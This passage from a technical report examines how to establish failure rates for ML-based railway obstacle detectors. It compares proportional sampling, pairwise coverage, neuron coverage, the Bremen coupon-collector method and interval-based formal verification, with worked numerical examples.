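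A program then draws classes at random according to their probabilities and turns each one into a concrete case. If a "fast" train is one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, for example, the program might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can render the case as an image, which needs no manual labelling because the program placed the objects. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes such a pipeline for detecting objects along railway tracks. The images can match the real mix of weather and signals without looking much like real photographs.

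The last part of the method is a stopping rule. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developer expects. The number of tests must be at least

n = (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a classifier whose failure rate is p, β is the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₀, and each z is the matching point on the bell curve (1.645 for a chance of 5%). If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, p is half that, and α and β are both 5%, the formula gives about 31,500 tests, of which about 22 may fail. The 3/p rule requires 2,995 tests, but none may fail, and a classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass only 22% of the time.

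Wiesbrock and Großmann check, as an example, a claimed failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. They ask for 9,326 tests and allow 513 failures. Since 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, a classifier with a true failure rate of 5.5%, the upper limit of the tolerance, would pass about half the time, which is too lenient for a safety argument.

Those 9,326 tests are also for a single class. Repeating them for every class would take far too many, so Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend giving more tests to the classes where they reduce the uncertainty most. A formula named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman allocates tests in proportion to φ√(μ(1 − μ)). Suppose fog makes up 1% of real use, and the classifier fails on 10% of foggy images and 0.01% of the others. Fog should then get about 23% of the tests, and the weights φ correct for the excess afterwards. (Wiesbrock and Großmann print the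 formula without the square root, which would give fog 90%.)

### Equal failure rates within a class

The method does not specify how finely to divide the ODD. Testers of conventional systems face the same question when, for example, they treat speeds from 30 to 80 km/h as one class and assume that a brake test at 35 km/h has the same outcome as one at 72. This assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis. A neural network can be right on one image and wrong on a nearly identical one, so Wiesbrock states the hypothesis in terms of rates and says the modeller should keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class.

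This matters because cases within a class are distributed differently in a simulator than in the real world. Suppose one class contains people standing 100 to 200 metres away, and the miss rate rises steadily from 1% at the near end to 9% at the far end. A simulator that samples distances evenly will give a miss rate of about 5%. If most people on this line cross at a spot first visible from the train at 190 metres, the true rate is above 8%, even if the probability assigned to the class as a whole is accurate.

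Wiesbrock admits that testers with realistic resources can hardly define such a division systematically. He advises modelling as finely as possible, because he thinks any approximation of the real mix is better than none. Checking even a single class takes many images. Suppose the classifier fails on 1 in 10,000 images in one half of the class and 2 in 10,000 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 235,000 images from each half. They would also have to guess where to split the class.

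A finer division also leaves fewer tests per class. If a class has no failures in n tests, Wiesbrock and Großmann estimate its failure rate as 1/(n + 1). With a thousand equally common classes and ten tests in each, the estimated overall failure rate would be 9%, even if the classifier got all 10,000 images right. If the images were a random sample from real use, the 3/p rule would give a limit of 0.03% for the same result, because it pools the tests from all classes.

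Pooling results can hide a serious difference between groups. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, it misses about one person in 100 million overall and so roughly meets the requirement. He concludes that testers must establish the limit for each group separately, with everything else in the proportions that apply to that group.

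### Covering pairs of attributes

Software testers have an older way of choosing test cases that needs no probabilities. They use a covering array, which is a list of test cases, as short as possible, in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs at least once. Suppose an ODD has twenty attributes, such as weather, clothing and distance, with five values each. There are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations, but only 4,750 pairs of values, because there are 190 pairs of attributes and 25 pairs of values for each. An image has a value for all twenty attributes, so it covers 190 of these pairs. The covering array therefore needs at least 25 images, and a few dozen are enough.

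The same idea applies to triples or larger groups. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset.

Covering all pairs leaves most larger combinations untested. Fifty images contain at most 57,000 of the 142,500 possible triples of values, so at least 60% are missing. A classifier might miss people only when they wear dark clothing, at dusk, on a wet track, and the test images might include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that covering every pair of image changes leaves the remaining changes unconstrained.

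Pairwise testing is still attractive because it works well for ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. The paper also notes that a fault may depend on a combination of more parameters than that, and that testers typically combine covering arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling.

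The number of pairs also depends on how testers define the attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions about images, shows this for the kind of change and its strength. If testers combine kind and strength into one attribute, two-way coverage requires testing every combination of the two with every value of each other attribute. If they list them separately, a smaller array is enough, but it guarantees less. Two teams can therefore both report 100% pair coverage after testing very different amounts.

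A pair also counts as covered after a single image. If the classifier fails on 10% of images with a certain pair of values, one such image has a 90% chance of not revealing the problem. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, name this as a limitation of the measure, and their railway experiment shows that it also misses conditions that are not on the list of labels. They examined RailSem19, a collection of 8,500 images filmed from trains and trams, with labels such as "fence", "human" and "rail track". The images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But fog was not one of the labels, and none of the test images showed it. When Sahu and Carlan added fog artificially, the network's score for marking out the track fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

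Higher coverage can also move a test result further from the accuracy that users would see. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on images selected from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, to cover all pairs, triples or groups of four values in a small ontology. They repeated the selections and compared each with a random sample of the same size. The selected images reflected the original mix less and less as coverage went from pairs to groups of four. This is expected, because a covering array includes rare combinations about as often as common ones. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that combinatorial testing compares sets, while machine learning usually compares probability distributions.

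The COCO experiment shows that the pass rate on a covering array is a poor estimate of accuracy, but not that covering arrays are bad at finding errors, which is their purpose. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a variant for images with several labels, which covers combinations of labels to find mistakes that occur only when certain objects appear together. Even for finding errors, coverage is only indirect evidence. *TestifAI* notes that existing methods of this kind concentrate on diverse inputs and do not predict how a combination of changes will affect the network. *M$^3$-Test* evaluates a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by input coverage alone, which seems a better approach.

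Coverage tools can suggest what to add to a test set, but they don't account for how likely each suggestion is. Sahu and Carlan give the example of "sunny with snow and a rainbow" and say that engineers should filter such suggestions by how probable they are in real life. This filtering again requires occurrence probabilities.

### Situations that nobody listed

Covering arrays and programs that sample from an ontology can include only what the modeller listed. If the modeller never thought of a hot-air balloon landing on the track, neither method will include one. Images sampled at random from real use can contain things that nobody thought of, and testers can use them to estimate how much is still missing.

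The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers sort n independently drawn images into types of situation and count the types that appear exactly once. The probability that the next image shows a type they have never seen is then about

(number of types seen once) / n

If 40 types appear once in 100,000 images, this gives 0.0004, or one image in 2,500.

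The estimate works because we can treat each image as new and check whether its type appears among the others. The type is missing from the others only if it occurred once, which is true of 40 of the 100,000 images. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen once in n images is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the types missing from a sample of n − 1 images.

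The estimate also has random error. If 15 other types appeared exactly twice, its standard error is about √(40 + 2 × 15)/100,000, or 0.00008.

Video can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the 100,000 images are frames from 1,000 clips, and each of 40 types appears in only one clip. Most of these types will appear in many frames of their clip, so hardly any will count as seen once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If testers count clips instead of frames, the estimate is 40/1,000, so about 4% of new clips will contain an unseen type.

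The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If every distinct pixel array is its own type, nearly all types appear once and the estimate is close to 1. This is correct, since the next photograph will almost certainly differ from every earlier one in some pixel, but it is useless. If the only types are "obstacle" and "no obstacle", the estimate is zero, which is equally useless. The types should be about as fine as the differences that affect the classifier, so choosing them relies again on the uniformity hypothesis.

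The classifier may well handle an unseen type correctly. But if the requirement allows one failure in 10,000 images, and four images in 10,000 show an unseen type, then testing only the known types, however thoroughly, cannot establish that the classifier meets the requirement. The 3/p rule doesn't have this problem if the test images are a random sample of real use, because such a sample includes these types as often as real use does.

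Driving and railway scenes probably have a long tail, meaning many situations that are each very rare but together are not. Suppose there are 10,000 such situations, each with a probability of one in 10 million per image, so together they account for one image in 1,000. In a million random images, testers can expect to see about 950 of them. The other 9,050 have a total probability of about 0.0009, which is about 90% of the tail. About 3,700 situations would remain unseen after 10 million images, and about 100 after 46 million. Barring side effects, repairing the classifier for one situation lowers the failure rate by at most one in 10 million, so Littlewood's point about rare software faults applies here too.

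### How many cells images would need

Testers could instead divide the set of images itself into small cells and test at least one image from each. The feasibility of this depends on the images' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to describe how they differ. Yang and Rinard's toy road images have 1,024 pixels each but an intrinsic dimension of two, because the camera's offset and angle determine the whole image. If testers divide each of these variables into five steps, they get 25 cells. With d variables they get 5^d cells, so each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by five.

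For real photographs nobody knows the variables, but researchers can estimate how many there are from the distances between images. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a method based on this relation to standard image collections. For ImageNet, whose images they treated as having 150,528 values each, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a neural network, varying only ten of its inputs, and the estimate was around ten.

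Other researchers think these figures are too low. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a related neighbour method and estimated a dimension of about 20 for small photographs of a single class. They treat such results as lower bounds because the method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it.

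Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, instead estimated the dimension with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. If one adds a little noise to an image, the model's correction points straight back towards the set of real images. The directions that never appear in these corrections run along the set, and counting them gives its dimension. On artificial data with 10 and 50 dimensions, the method returned 11 and 51. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method gives 66 for handwritten images of the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas Pope and colleagues had estimated 7 to 13 for all ten digits together.

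| Images | Estimated dimension | Cells with five steps per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Toy road | 2 (known) | 25 |
| Handwritten digits (Pope and colleagues) | 7 to 13 | 78,000 to 1.2 billion |
| ImageNet (Pope and colleagues) | 26 to 43 | 1.5 × 10^18 to 1.1 × 10^30 |
| Handwritten digit 1 (diffusion model) | 66 | 1.4 × 10^46 |
| Handwritten digit 9 (diffusion model) | 152 | 2 × 10^106 |

None of these estimates of dimension is reliable. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues found in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) that existing estimators become less accurate as the data become more complex, and that their own diffusion-based method gives different results on photographs depending on the network's architecture. A train's forward camera also records a narrower range of scenes than ImageNet contains, so its images may have a lower dimension. But even ten variables with five steps each make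 almost 10 million cells, and at the lowest estimate for ImageNet, collecting one image per cell would be infeasible.

Pope and colleagues remark that networks often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, far fewer than the number of cells. In their experiments, data of higher intrinsic dimension needed more training images to reach the same test error, while the number of pixels hardly mattered. A trained network evidently does well in many cells from which it has seen no examples. However, testers who rely on this for every cell are assuming the generalisation they set out to prove.

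### Where the probabilities come from

Proportional sampling doesn't have to visit every cell, but it requires knowing the proportions. Wiesbrock takes them from public sources where he can. Weather institutes publish how often it rains or is foggy, and wind speeds in Germany follow a well-known family of curves that can be described with a few parameters. He suggests that railway institutes could supply the frequency of each type of line. Where he has no data, he makes simple assumptions, for instance that a stretch of track is equally likely to have any number of sections from three to seven.

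Wiesbrock wants the customer, the developer and the testers to agree on the finished model before testing begins, and notes that auditors could check it against recorded statistics. This is an advantage over an ordinary test set, whose proportions usually depend on how somebody happened to collect the images. But the most important frequencies for obstacle detection may be the hardest to find. Weather stations routinely record fog, while probably nobody records a person crossing the track between two trains.

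Rough estimates of how often attributes occur can still be useful for selecting test images. Wiesbrock and Großmann trained a classifier on PETA, a collection of pedestrian images, and its developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. When they selected test images evenly across the classes, they measured a significantly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result much closer to 95.5%, and it made little difference whether they took the frequencies from PETA or estimated them from web statistics and their own experience. Modelling the dependencies between attributes improved the match further. However, they drew all these images from the training data, so the experiment shows that estimated proportions can reproduce the developer's figure, but not that they can predict accuracy in use.

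The error caused by a wrong proportion depends on how much the classifier's failure rate varies between classes. If the model of the operating domain gives each class a share φ′ when the true share is φ, and the classifier's failure rate in that class is μ, the calculated overall failure rate is off by Σ (φ′ − φ) × μ. This is zero if the failure rate is the same in every class. Suppose instead that a classifier misses 20% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% otherwise. If the domain model puts fog at 0.5% of encounters with obstacles, the calculated miss rate is 0.11%. If the true share is 2%, the actual rate is 0.41%, nearly four times as high. Testing on more images drawn from the same domain model would not reveal the mistake and would only make testers more confident in the wrong figure.

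It would help to report the failure rate for each class and calculate the overall rate for a range of plausible class shares. If fog could make up 0.5% to 4% of encounters, the overall miss rate in this example is between 0.11% and 0.81%, and a safety argument should use the higher figure.

A railway that doesn't trust any estimate of how common each class is could require the same limit on the miss rate in every class, since the limit would then hold for any mix of those classes. With 100 classes and a limit of one miss in 10,000, showing this with 95% confidence for each class takes 29,956 images of obstacles per class, or about 3 million in total, with no misses. If the 95% confidence has to apply to all 100 classes at once, the total rises to about 7.6 million.

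## Coverage measured inside the network

The classes in the previous section come from people's descriptions of the ODD. These descriptions may separate images that the network processes in the same way, or group images that it processes differently. Testers can instead record what the network's parts do while it classifies the test images, and measure how much of its possible internal behaviour the tests have reached.

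The idea of coverage comes from software testing. Suppose a program brakes a train early if it is travelling faster than 80 km/h and brakes normally otherwise. A test at 50 km/h runs only one branch, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the other. A tester measuring branch coverage would report 50% and add a test at 100 km/h. Low coverage means that the tests have missed part of the program, though a program with full coverage can still contain mistakes.

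Branch coverage is of little use for testing a neural network. A typical image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test image runs practically the whole program, and testers need a different measure of coverage.

### Neuron coverage and its successors

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. A neuron is a unit of the network that adds up weighted inputs and passes on one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. Suppose a very small network has four neurons, and testers run three images through it:

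| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Image 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Image 3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 covers neurons A and D, image 2 adds B, and image 3 adds nothing. C stays below the threshold throughout, so neuron coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.4, coverage would be 100%.

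Later measures use more of the information in the table. k-multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron had on the training images into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, there are 20 sections. The three images reach three sections each for A, B and D and two for C, so coverage is 11 out of 20, or 55%. Neuron boundary coverage measures the share of regions outside the training range that the tests reach. Each neuron has one region below the range and one above, so there are eight regions here, and the three images reach none of them.

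The same three images therefore score 75%, 100%, 55% or 0%, depending on the measure and its settings. Even a score of 100% can leave a lot untested. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2^1000 (about 10^301) patterns of activity, counting only whether each neuron is above or below its threshold, and a handful of these patterns can be enough to cover every neuron.

In 2023, Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, a measure that needs no thresholds or sections. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the activations. For a layer, it is the average size of the covariances between neurons, and the total for the network is the sum over all layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and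 −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any image that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the images. If testers start with +10 and −10, they ignore the other two and get 100. If they start with +5 and −5, they get 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer alone contributed over 89% of the total. Since the score has no upper limit, testers also can't use it to decide when to stop.

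### Whether higher coverage goes with finding more errors

Many test generators use coverage as a guide. They alter a set of starting images, keep the altered images that raise coverage, alter those again, and continue until they reach a target or run out of time. The assumption, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* explains, is that testers are more likely to find errors if they reach more of the network's behaviour. The survey covers 89 papers, the earliest from 2017, and still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

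The evidence for this assumption is weak. Summarising earlier experiments, Kim and colleagues report that higher coverage does not always go with a better network, and that coverage is often a less effective guide than methods that search for errors directly. In one of these experiments, by Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, raising neuron coverage could produce less natural images and correlate negatively with finding faults.

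A test set that reveals many failures can also have lower coverage than one that reveals none. Suppose a classifier misses the people in all 100 images of a test set taken at dusk. The images are so similar that they may activate much the same neurons. Another set of 10,000 varied images, all of which the classifier gets right, may have high coverage. Kim and colleagues make this argument about test sets that contain only edge cases. They note that in ordinary software, too, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less of the program than a broad set of tests that all pass. They recommend that a test set include ordinary cases as well as edge cases.

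Another difficulty is that most studies count adversarial examples as errors. These are images altered slightly to make the network fail. Yuan and colleagues found that many measures give higher coverage to adversarial examples than to ordinary test images. But they also altered 1,000 images in a similar way without changing the network's answers, and every measure they compared except their own failed to rank the 10,000 original images above these 1,000. They concluded that the other measures were responding to the alterations, whether or not the network made a mistake.

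Kim and colleagues reply that such images are not necessarily poor tests, because the alterations bring them closer to the point where the network's answer changes. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by introducing artificial faults that imitate developers' mistakes, then counted how many each test set exposed. The original images exposed 44 and the altered versions 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse.

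Even if coverage were a good guide to errors, it would not give an error rate. Kim and colleagues also tried a measure that sorts images into clusters and counts the clusters a test set reaches. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 formed 40 clusters, so 40 well-chosen images were enough to reach all of them. If 40 random images produce no failures, the 3/p rule excludes only error rates above about 7%. Images chosen for coverage do not support even that limit, because they are not a random sample.

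Wiesbrock similarly thinks that tests of a network's internal structure can point to systematic errors, but says they do not address the proof of validity. Coverage may also help a team that has more images than it can label, since labelling the ones that reach new internal states avoids some repetition.

### Grouping images by how the network processes them

A group at the University of Bremen has tried to combine a network's internal structure with probability. Gleirscher and colleagues outlined the method in their paper on freight trains, and *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. The method divides the images that a network classifies as obstacles into groups, then uses random tests to estimate the probability that an obstacle belongs to none of these groups.

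The groups come from a geometric theory by Benfenati and Marta. They treat the set of all images as a space with one coordinate per pixel value, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Each layer of the network is a map from one space to the next:

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ

M₀ contains the images, the spaces in between contain the activations of the hidden layers, and Mₙ contains the outputs. The theory requires smooth maps, which have no jumps or kinks. Λ denotes all the maps applied in sequence. If the output Λ(p) for an image p is a single number, the distance between two images p and q is defined as |Λ(p) − Λ(q)|, the absolute difference between their outputs. Mathematicians call this pulling the output metric back to the input space.

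This distance can be zero for two quite different images. For example, if an image has only two pixels, of brightness x and y, and the network outputs x + y, then the images (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3) both give 0.8, so the distance between them is zero. Gradually brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount turns the first image into the second without changing the output along the way. A small step that changes the pixels by dx and dy has length |dx + dy|, so every step on this path has length zero. Such a path is called a null curve, and its directions are called null vectors.

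Two images are equivalent if a null curve joins them. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) shows that the images with a given output form a surface, which may have several separate pieces, and that each piece is one equivalence class. According to *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), an image stays in its class when moved along the null vectors and enters another class when moved in a non-null direction.

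The separate pieces are important for the Bremen method. Suppose a two-pixel classifier outputs "obstacle" whenever the brightness of the pixels differs by more than 0.5. It classifies both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) as obstacles, but any continuous path between them passes through an image with two equally bright pixels, where the output is "no obstacle". The obstacle images therefore form two equivalence classes, "bright on the left" and "bright on the right". In a real network, the definition doesn't guarantee that the classes correspond to different kinds of obstacle, such as cars and fallen trees. A null curve may pass through images that no camera would record, and it can join a photograph of a car to one of a tree as long as the network's output stays the same along the whole curve.

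For programs that process images without a neural network, Gleirscher and colleagues use a simpler definition, closer to branch coverage. Two images belong to the same class if the program takes the same path through its code for both.

### Changes in the Bremen report

Real networks have kinks because many of their neurons apply ReLU(x), which equals x for positive x and zero otherwise. Benfenati and Marta replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, which gets closer to ReLU as k increases. Peleska and colleagues show that this approximation is unnecessary. They keep the network's original functions, which are smooth except at the kinks, and replace most of the geometry with ordinary calculus.

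They also define the output so that it is constant whenever the network detects no obstacle. Suppose the network gives scores p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1, where the last score stands for "no obstacle" and the others for types of obstacle. The output is then

Λ = ReLU(p₁ − pₖ) + ReLU(p₂ − pₖ) + … + ReLU(pₖ₋₁ − pₖ)

With scores of 0.7 for a person, 0.2 for a vehicle and 0.1 for no obstacle, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and any positive value means that the network has detected an obstacle. With scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it gives zero. A similar formula for each type of obstacle gives zero exactly when that type has the highest score. The formula for persons therefore gives zero for every image that the network classifies as a person, even if the images' scores differ. The smooth approximation is never exactly zero, and its output would change slightly with the scores, which would split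 the images classified as a person among infinitely many thin classes.

Finding the classes is still difficult. With 784 pixels and a single output number, there are at least 783 independent null directions at every point. A grid with only two points in each of these directions would have about 10^235 points. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) therefore uses random walks to explore classes with many dimensions. Peleska and colleagues now identify classes while running the statistical tests, instead of trying to list them all beforehand. This saves work, but a search can miss a null curve that connects two images, so testers may count one class as two.

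### The coupon collector's test

Once the classes are known, Gleirscher and colleagues draw obstacle images at random from a large database until they have at least one from every class. Working out how many images they need to draw is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets that each contain one random coupon until the set is complete.

For ten equally likely classes, the first image always belongs to a new class. The next has a 9 in 10 chance of doing so, which takes 10/9 draws on average, and the one after that takes 10/8. The expected total is

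10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3

so testers need about 29 draws on average, and 51 for a 95% chance of having seen every class.

If the classes have different probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))) dx

To see why, suppose images arrive at random moments, on average one per second. The probability that at least one image from class i has arrived within x seconds is 1 − e^(−pᵢx). Multiplying these probabilities across the classes gives the probability that every class has appeared, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability that at least one is still missing. Integrating that result over time gives the average waiting time in seconds, which is also the average number of images needed. This average depends most on the rarest class. If one of the ten classes has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the others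 are equally likely, the average rises from 29 images to about 1,000.

In one verification run, testers draw images until every class has appeared. If an obstacle image fits none of the classes, the network has classified it as "no obstacle", which is a miss. If there are many misses, developers add training images, retrain the network, determine the new classes and start again. Otherwise, testers carry out many runs to estimate the probability of each class and the number of draws that is almost always enough for every class to appear.

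The final step tests for a class that the runs may have overlooked. Testers suppose that there is one more class of obstacle images that the network misses, with probability p_u. They reduce the other probabilities to make room for it, calculate how many runs are needed to see every class including this one, and carry out the additional runs. If the extra class doesn't appear, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the original set of classes is complete.

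### An undiscovered class of 1 in 10,000

This conclusion depends on the value of p_u. Suppose there are ten equally likely known classes and an undiscovered one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Seeing all ten known classes takes about 29 draws on average, while seeing the undiscovered one takes 10,000. For a 95% chance of seeing it, testers need 29,956 draws. Plain random testing requires the same number, so dividing the draws into runs makes no difference. If a run takes about 29 draws on average, testers need about 1,020 runs. If no new class appears in those runs, testers can conclude that obstacles outside the set probably make up less than 1 in 10,000 draws, but not that the set is complete.

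Gleirscher and colleagues reject plain random testing because it takes too many images to estimate small probabilities. They cite a calculation that estimating a misclassification probability of 10^−12 would require about 10^13 samples. But their own test would need about 3 × 10^12 draws to find an undiscovered class with that probability, which is no more feasible.

The known classes don't help because, by definition, they contain only images that the network classifies as obstacles. Testers who draw one image from each class therefore learn nothing about the obstacles that the network fails to detect. If they stopped after 29 draws, the average needed to cover every class, and had seen no misses, they could exclude only miss rates above about 10%. If a network's obstacle images formed one connected class, the first detected obstacle would complete the set.

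Better analysis of the network does not reduce the number of images that testers need. Suppose two railways use the same classifier. It recognises every obstacle on the first railway, but on the second, one obstacle in 10,000 is a grey tarpaulin, which it misses. The network's weights, layers, null curves and equivalence classes are the same on both railways, so testers can find the difference only by using images of real obstacles. They still need 29,956 of these images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tarpaulin.

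The changes in the Bremen report do not solve this problem. Using the original functions makes the classes more accurate, and identifying the classes during testing lets testing start sooner, but neither provides information about which obstacles occur on a railway. The same argument applies to any statistical test that combines an analysis of the network with random images. Such a test can need fewer images only if it adds an assumption about the world. For instance, if testers knew that every undiscovered kind of obstacle made up at least 1% of all obstacles, 299 images would be enough to find any one such kind with 95% confidence. But the geometry of the network cannot justify this assumption.

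For the railway in the paper, plain random testing might even be feasible. The hazard calculation uses an example in which each detection channel misses 4% of obstacles. It takes only 74 random obstacle images without a miss to exclude a rate of 4% or more at 95% confidence, and no equivalence classes are necessary. (Whether rates this high are acceptable depends on combining several channels whose failures are independent, which is a separate question.)

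Developers may still find the classes useful. If no real obstacle falls into one of them, the network may have learned to react to something irrelevant, which could cause false alarms. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend running another structural test before the statistical one, so that developers don't have to repeat the statistical test after retraining. This structural test looks for pairs of similar images, such as two similar vehicles on a level crossing, where the network detects one and misses the other. It uses a coverage measure by Youcheng Sun and colleagues that checks how the network builds complex features out of simpler ones.

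### The image database and Wiesbrock's objections

The coupon collector's test assumes that testers have a large database of images of obstacles on tracks and can select from it at random, so that the kind of obstacle in one draw is independent of the kinds in the others. The database also has to be representative of the railway. If it has no images of tarpaulins, for example, the test can't reveal that the network misses them, however many images the testers draw.

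Gleirscher and colleagues also put each image back after drawing it, so the number of draws can be much larger than the number of images. If testers draw 30,000 times from a database of 5,000 independent images from real operation, they will see each image about six times on average. They still have only 5,000 images' worth of evidence about the railway, which can exclude miss rates above about 0.06%. Testing each image once would provide the same evidence with less work.

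In 2023, Peleska and colleagues wrote that no public database of railway obstacles existed, so their practical example is a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. They acknowledge that such networks are fairly small, but think the example is enough to show that the method can handle high-dimensional images and the usual types of layer. They planned to apply it to railway images once more data became available. The Görlitz images have appeared since, but they show amateur actors at a test centre, so they are not a random sample of the obstacles that trains meet.

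Wiesbrock doubts that this way of dividing up images can work for more complex recognition systems. The digits example does not show whether it can, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has almost 200 times as many values as an MNIST image. A working program for large images would remove this objection, but the argument about the two railways would still apply.

Wiesbrock's other objection concerns the data. He says the Bremen report contains two approaches. The first treats the network as a black box and each test as an independent pass or fail, and according to him it needs about as many images as his own method. The second uses the classes together with the training and validation data, and he says it gives stronger estimates of the sample size. But he adds that it assumes these data are complete and representative, so it cannot detect bias or gaps in them. If the second approach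 does need fewer images, the likely reason is this assumption, which is also a large part of what a safety argument would have to establish.

Wiesbrock's report is dated 22 September 2026, so the Bremen group has had little time to respond. Their earlier publications answer part of the objection. In the procedure Gleirscher and colleagues describe, developers retrain the network if many obstacle images fit none of the classes. Testing can therefore reveal gaps in the training data, unless the database has the same gaps. Peleska and colleagues also say that nobody can formally prove that the training and validation data are sufficient for a network to handle every input in its ODD correctly.

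## Formal proofs over regions of the input space

A test gives the network's output for one image. Formal verification uses a program, called a verifier, to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has recorded. If such proofs could cover every image in the ODD, a safety argument would not have to rely on samples.

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) explain that a verifier needs a network, a condition on its input, and a condition on its output that describes unwanted behaviour. The conditions are usually linear inequalities, such as "the first pixel has a brightness between 0.8 and 1". The verifier searches the region defined by the input condition for an input that leads to the unwanted output. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it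 proves that there is none, the unwanted behaviour cannot occur in that region.

### A proof for an image with two pixels

The two-pixel classifier in the previous section outputs "obstacle" if the brightness of its pixels, x and y, differs by more than 0.5. A network can calculate this difference with two neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

output = a + b

For the image (0.9, 0.1), a is 0.8 and b is 0, so the output is 0.8 and the classifier reports an obstacle. To prove that it still does if each pixel changes by up to 0.1, we can calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. In this region, x is between 0.8 and 1, and y is between 0 and 0.2. Therefore x − y is between 0.6 and 1, and so is a. Since y − x is always negative, b is 0. The output is then between 0.6 and 1, so the classifier reports an obstacle for every image in the region.

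Intervals are too coarse to prove some true statements. Suppose a network computes a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x), and outputs a + b. When x and y are between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. Interval calculation gives a range of 0 to 1 for both a and b, so it allows an output of 2. It doesn't account for the fact that a and b cannot both be positive. A verifier can prove the bound of 1 by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, then b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. Otherwise a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

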